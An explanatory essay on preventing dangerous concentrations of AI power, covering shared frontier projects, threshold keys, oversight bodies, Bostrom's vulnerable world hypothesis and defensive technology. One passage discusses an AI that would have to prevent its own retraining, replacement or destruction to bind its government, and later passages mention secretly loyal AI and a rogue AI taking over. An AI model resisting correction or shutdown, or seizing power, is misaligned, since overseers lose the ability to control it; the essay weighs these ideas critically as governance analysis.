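Under Forethought's plan, the project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that nobody could unlock them without six founders. This protects the weights in storage, but to use the model the project has to decrypt them inside working data centres, half of them in the United States, the host country. Secure chips might keep the weights hidden even there, but if the chips failed, the host would have the complete weights. The host would also have the American companies that built the model, which could train another with the same methods. Bostrom instead suggests keeping copies of the weights abroad. The host would still have the model, but it would not be the only one.

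Half of the computing power in Forethought's proposed project would be outside the United States, and Bostrom's company would also build abroad where security allowed. If the host seized its half, its partners would still have the other half. But each partner could also seize the data centres on its own territory, so the arrangement relies on the partners staying united. Building abroad would also take longer, because data centre projects move faster in the United States than in most other countries.

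Bostrom proposes that the project's data centres run only while they receive signed messages from enough countries. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not. This prevents one government from extracting concessions by threatening to shut the project down. Forethought's plan gives all the founders access to the shutdown switches but does not say how many must agree to use them. If any founder could act alone, a small one such as New Zealand could shut down the project.

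But the host controls the buildings, so it could look for a way around the switches before breaking its word, or train a copy at a site without switches. The partners would need permanent inspectors and hardware that they and the host both trusted. They would also have to persuade the host to accept that foreigners could turn off machines its hospitals and armed forces might depend on.

### What middle powers can bargain with

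Countries without frontier AI have the most leverage before the host gets its lead. A 2026 newsletter post from Forethought proposes that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get, in return for chips and diplomatic support. It adds that they should be ready to supply China instead if Washington refuses. The author, who lives in Britain and admits to a bias, does not advise them to build their own frontier models, because catching up would be so hard.

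The threat to sell advanced chip-making machines to China is hard to believe at present. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led group to secure supplies for AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A member that carried out the threat would have to leave the group and would probably risk losing American military protection.

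Trading data centre capacity for access to AI models is more realistic than a shared project. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to build a gigawatt of capacity in one or two years could ask an AI company for equal access to its models in return. Companies want to spread their political risk, and a large data centre now takes about 18 to 24 months to build. But the US government can override the company, as it did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners.

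Any joint position also has to survive attempts to divide it. Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members investment and exemptions from export controls, and he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a rival project. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and have them commit most of their money and machines in advance so that leaving would be expensive. In the autumn of 2026, 20 countries and the EU jointly called for measures to control frontier models, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out that Britain did not sign.

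The Forethought post suggests that allies should be able to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access after gaining its lead. Few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed ally over a broken contract, and Washington would know it. Remote switches are a more believable threat because using them need not start a war. They would work well against a government with a modest lead that still bought its chip-making machines from Europe. They would delay a government that could rebuild its data centres in secret by some months, which might give its partners enough time to respond, but its promise of access would no longer bind it.

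The post's last resort is to build the promise into the AI itself by training it to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. On the hopeful view, Washington would give up little, since it could still grow rich and defend itself, and its allies would have less reason to threaten its data centres. But the United States could retrain the model, replace it or destroy the machines it runs on. The promise would be truly binding only if the AI could prevent all of this, which would mean permanently giving it military and political power. Inspectors would then have to judge whether the AI could defeat its own government, which the post compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

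## Who restrains the intermediary, and what does spreading power cost?

An AI that could hold its own government to a promise would need somebody to restrain it. Every neutral body that enforces rules on powerful parties has this problem. The strongest party can ignore a body that is too weak, but whoever captures one strong enough to make everyone comply gets the kind of power its founders wanted nobody to have.

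The World Trade Organization, which judges trade disputes between governments, is near the weak end. It can't force a government to obey, so it can only let the winner of a case retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend trade obligations worth $21 million a year, but the United States still did not open its market.

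The campaign group PauseAI has proposed one of the stronger intermediaries. According to The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series on how AI could leave ordinary people without bargaining power, this global body would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters, and it could overrule individual countries. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, would exceed that limit. PauseAI concedes that such a body could be "a single point of failure".

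### Three keys out of five

Founders can make a powerful institution safer through threshold control, so that no one person controls it. Suppose that seizing the system takes three of its five trustees, and that an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker corrupts exactly three trustees 0.81% of the time (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) and four or five 0.05% of the time. The risk of seizure is therefore about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single trustee.

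Now add a 5% chance that one government can coerce all five, perhaps because they live in the same country. The risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. Most of the protection has gone, and recruiting more trustees does not bring it back:

| Trustees needed | Risk of seizure if they are independent | Risk with the 5% chance of coercion | Chance that corrupt trustees can block a proper decision |
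|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% | 0.09% |

Choosing trustees whom the same government can't reach helps much more. If a government could coerce only two of the five, it would still need one of the other three, and the total risk would be about 2.2%. Trustees in several countries are safer only if the threshold is higher than the number any one government can reach. SWIFT had no such threshold, so the United States could press it without Europe's help.

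Raising the threshold also weakens the body. If four of the five trustees must agree, a seizure is very unlikely, but any two corrupt trustees can stop the body from acting.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, shows how quickly a signature threshold can fail. In April 2026 thieves took about $280 million from it after gaining the powers of its Security Council, as Garcia (2026) reported in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*. The council had five members, but the attacker needed only two signatures. According to the security company BlockSec, the attacker tricked two members into signing malicious instructions in advance, then held the instructions back until the right moment.

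Even if five trustees are independent and each has a 10% chance of being corrupted, a rule that lets any two of them act fails 8.1% of the time, which is hardly better than the 10% for a single trustee. One attacker could deceive both of Drift's signers with similar requests, so their failures were not independent. An attacker can also reach several trustees at once if they share an employer, a signing program or a source of money.

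### Several bodies instead of one

Governments could also set up several bodies whose work overlaps. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) recommends this for the global governance of AI, arguing that overlapping authorities at different levels make the system more resilient and that countries can learn from one another's methods.

How much the overlap helps depends on the job. Suppose there are five auditors, each with an independent 10% chance of being under somebody's control. If any one of them can publish a warning, the chance that an attacker controls all five and can suppress it is 1 in 100,000. If the five are instead licensing bodies and a developer needs approval from only one, there is a 41% chance that at least one is corrupt and will approve anything. If the developer needs approval from all five, there is the same 41% chance that a corrupt one can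 block an honest applicant. Overlapping bodies are therefore good at raising an alarm and keeping a service available, but bad at refusing permission. A majority vote would help, but only to the extent that the bodies are independent.

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a short book on democracy and AI, applies the idea to AI auditors. Several companies are close to building very capable AI, and Fisher proposes that each company's system audit all the others, so that a hidden fault would survive only if every auditor failed at once. This is a sensible use of competition, but models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, as the research on AI judges found, and the most capable ones come from American companies, which are all subject to the same government.

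A government that had stopped obeying courts could give orders to every such body on its territory, however many there were. Only those abroad would survive, and they would help only people who could still connect to them. Overlapping bodies cope better with rapid change in AI, provided they already exist. A bank or hospital with accounts at two providers can switch in a day, but nobody can build a second provider that fast.

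### A separation of powers for AI

The American constitution divides power among branches of government that can obstruct one another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to extend this to AI by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and private enterprises. They argue that systems which screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan already exercise power, so society should plan for that power as it does for the power of companies. They do not claim that AI is conscious or a person.

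In their scheme each actor can check the others. The state can ban an AI system, companies can limit what it does, and people can refuse to use it. AI can also limit the state, for example by moving faster than regulators. They favour a mixture of local and central safeguards, which they trace to James Madison, one of the constitution's main designers. Communities could refuse to have AI systems deployed in their area, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed. Central bodies would investigate misuse and could demand evidence. AI could not sentence criminals or decide asylum claims. Governments and citizens would also have public AI, so that they did not depend entirely on companies.

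Most of these safeguards are useful whether or not AI counts as a fourth actor, but the idea that it does is harder to defend. Madison's design works because different people hold the offices and want to protect them. An AI that obeys the president adds to the power of an existing branch instead of forming a separate one. A secret loyalty would make this worse, because the AI would look independent. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also leave open who should answer for the harm an AI system does, and its owner might welcome the chance to blame the AI.

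They are more persuasive about why an AI intermediary would be fragile. Its authority comes from the institution that uses it, and when it fails it cannot explain itself or promise to reform. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams and used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. An AI arbitrator shared by rivals would need people who could defend and correct its decisions.

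Fisher deals more directly with a ruler who wants to break the law. He argues that democracies depend on "implicit guardrails", such as soldiers who would refuse to fire on civilians and officials who would tell the press. Automation removes these people, so he would give Congress and the courts their own AI. In a story set in 2030, a president asks the FBI's AI to build a case against his political opponents. It refuses because the order is illegal, so the president claims that one of them is a terrorist. Congress's sealed AI system reads every instruction the president gives and passes this one to a committee of senators. Congress has as much computing power for oversight as the president has for governing. To avoid leaking secrets, the system keeps no record of instructions that look proper.

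Of the three answers, this one is best suited to fast AI, because the overseer works as quickly as the system it oversees. But it has to start early. Fisher points out that people can trust an AI auditor only if it comes from a chain of systems that began with one humans built and checked. Once companies have automated the creation of AI, it may be too late to start such a chain.

Oversight alone does not stop anyone. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, defying a federal court's desegregation order. The court had no soldiers of its own, and the students could attend safely only after President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort them. If a president defied the court, and the army's AI obeyed him whatever the law said, Fisher's senators would know about the crime within minutes but could do little about it. Fisher's scheme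 therefore depends on the government's AI refusing unlawful orders, and on nobody being able to retrain it secretly.

### Can existing institutions cope?

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib place more trust in the institutions democracies already have. By liberalism they mean market economies under democratic government. They argue that people who write about the long-term future underrate the power of institutions to steer societies away from disaster. Their main example is Karl Marx, who saw that industry was holding down wages and concentrating wealth, and concluded that capitalism would collapse. It did not collapse in the liberal democracies, where voters obtained welfare states and governments broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil, though nobody could have planned the details in advance.

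Part of their explanation comes from a political science theory about whom a leader has to please. A dictator who depends on a few generals can buy their loyalty with houses and money. An elected leader needs the support of millions and can't afford to bribe them all, so it is cheaper to provide schools and roads that everyone can use. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why advanced AI would change this. Even if one private company owned all the AI that did the world's work, they say, a majority could easily vote to tax it or take it over.

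They also reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue, much as Hadshar does, that a government relying on AI revenue might neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. Unlike an oil state, which owns its oil, sells it abroad and needs only a few people to extract it, a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production.

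This works if many people own the AI. If a few do, the government needs only those few to cooperate, and a data centre, like an oil well, needs few staff. The theory about leaders can also support the opposite conclusion. Elections count because soldiers and officials carry out the result. If AI took over their work, a leader could keep power with a much smaller group of supporters, and the theory predicts that the leader would favour that group and neglect everyone else.

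Goldstein and Salib say little about a government that ignores its courts. They respond to the fear that an AI-equipped state could make revolt impossible by suggesting that the AI agents might have goals that conflict with the leader's. That is not very reassuring, since most developers are working to prevent such conflicts. They also doubt that anyone could lock in a permanent regime, because no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance. They see no obvious path to such dominance "if AGI emerges in liberal democracies", and much of their argument depends on that condition.

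Goldstein and Salib's historical evidence is also about slow change. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by around 1880, but the Supreme Court did not order its break-up until 1911. An economic leader that started with a tenth of world output and doubled its output every year would pass half in a little over three years. If AI progress is closer to the pace of industrialisation, they are probably right to expect voters and courts to adjust.

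They want institutions to change. If AI systems could vote, for example, whoever could afford the most compute could create the most voters, so they suggest limiting AI's total share of the vote, probably in the constitution. Their case seems strongest as a warning against abandoning democratic institutions for an untested world authority, and weaker as a prediction that those institutions will act in time.

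### A technology too dangerous to share

All three answers treat concentrated power as the main danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains how spread-out power could be worse. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, so they are relying on the urn containing no black ones.

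His main illustration is the atomic bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, any science student could eventually have worked out how to destroy a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would have done it, out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion or just to see what would happen.

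Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point acquire abilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no world body can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

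The more people have a weapon, the more likely it is that someone will use it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so regardless of punishment. If each person who has the weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that somebody does is 0.1% with 1,000 holders and 63% with a million. Leaving the weapon to a single government with a 10% chance of abusing it would be safer than spreading it to more than about 105,000 people. Neutral infrastructure doesn't protect against this because it treats everyone alike, including people who want to kill.

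Concentration might also reduce reckless racing. Before the first nuclear test, scientists checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1% risk that would take ten more years to rule out. They would have wanted the world to wait, but they might well have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not. Laboratories and governments racing to build AI face a similar choice, and a developer without rivals could wait.

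The third argument is about war. During the Cold War, submarines that nobody could find let each side strike back after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. If the submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have survived, and fear alone could have started a war. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might one day give an advantage to whoever strikes first. An authority that could prevent any state from using such a weapon would remove the danger. Without one, the two superpowers failed for decades to abolish weapons that both knew could destroy them.

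Bostrom therefore considers two remedies, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He estimates it would cost $140 a person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says global governance could even come from one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency.

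Bostrom also lists the dangers of these remedies. He warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow experiments that could show a better way. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, so The Intelligence Curse overstates his position when it says that he "proposes" the Panopticon.

### The case for defence

The Intelligence Curse accepts that a catastrophe is possible, but argues for using technology to remove the threat, which would also remove the reason to centralise power. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing sewage for new pathogens, and cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light in ventilation systems. To defend against hackers, it suggests using AI to rewrite old software and to prove mathematically that programs are secure.

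The essays also defend this recommendation on political grounds. They predict that a disaster clearly attributable to AI would make emergency powers popular, and they doubt that governments would give those powers back. Their example is Soviet communism, whose founders promised that a temporary dictatorship would give way to a stateless society, but which led to Stalin. They conclude that people who care about liberty should be the strongest supporters of defences against AI disasters.

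Defences change Bostrom's arithmetic. This table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds, again assuming that one holder in a million tries:

| People who have the weapon | No defence | Defences stop 90% of attacks | Defences stop 99% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

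Each time defences become ten times better, ten times as many people can have the weapon at the same risk. The essays recommend several imperfect layers of defence. Three layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together let through only 0.8% if they failed independently. But like Drift's signers, they might not, because one clever method could get past all three.

Bostrom also wants defensive technology to arrive first, but he expects it only to buy time where destroying is permanently easier than protecting. No known defence would protect a city from a nuclear explosion in its centre. Defenders seem to have a better chance in biology and computer security, the cases the essays mainly discuss.

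Defence also requires some centralisation. The essays propose that governments require DNA companies to check who their customers are. Bostrom suggests replacing privately owned DNA synthesis machines with a service from a few closely monitored providers. Under either proposal, somebody would have to run a checkpoint that every biologist depends on, with trustees, audits and appeals. But the checkpoint would be narrow, and capturing it would not give anyone control of an army or an economy.

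Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* also proposes a middle way. It would ban AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability, restrict the release of dangerous models, and spread the benefits through public or non-profit developers and AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. It argues that open models probably would not spread power by themselves, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. However, this plan also needs an enforcer strong enough to impose the ban on every laboratory in the world.

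Because AI might escape human control, people often argue that a single careful developer would be safest. The Intelligence Curse replies that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over if everyone else had capable AI too. It grants that this argument fails if the rogue system can improve itself extremely quickly.

### Evidence that would favour either side

The balance between attack and defence can be partly measured. Testers could order disguised fragments of dangerous pathogens from DNA companies, count how many get through, and repeat the test as AI improves. In computer security, the useful comparison is between the time it takes to repair a flaw after its discovery and the time attackers need to exploit it. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 will test this balance. If banks and governments replace the weak methods before anyone else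 discovers the attacks, that will support the case for defence, although two companies' decision to keep the details secret will have helped.

Evidence that untrained people could build a weapon of mass destruction with widely available AI would favour Bostrom's side, especially if the materials were also easy to get. Signs that a state could use AI to disarm a nuclear rival in a single attack would too. If skill, equipment and materials remained serious obstacles, the case for spreading access would be stronger.

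Centralising is only safe if emergency powers end, so how governments behave is also evidence. In 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew its directive against Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, which slightly weakens the fear that such powers last. The administration then kept its framework for reviewing models secret, which strengthens that fear.

Waiting for clear evidence is also risky. Bostrom warns that the time between discovering a black ball and needing protection from it could be as short as hours or days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but acknowledges that this would make oppression more likely. A disaster would be the clearest evidence that he was right. If The Intelligence Curse is right about politics, a disaster would also lead governments to centralise power, even if better defences could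 have prevented it.
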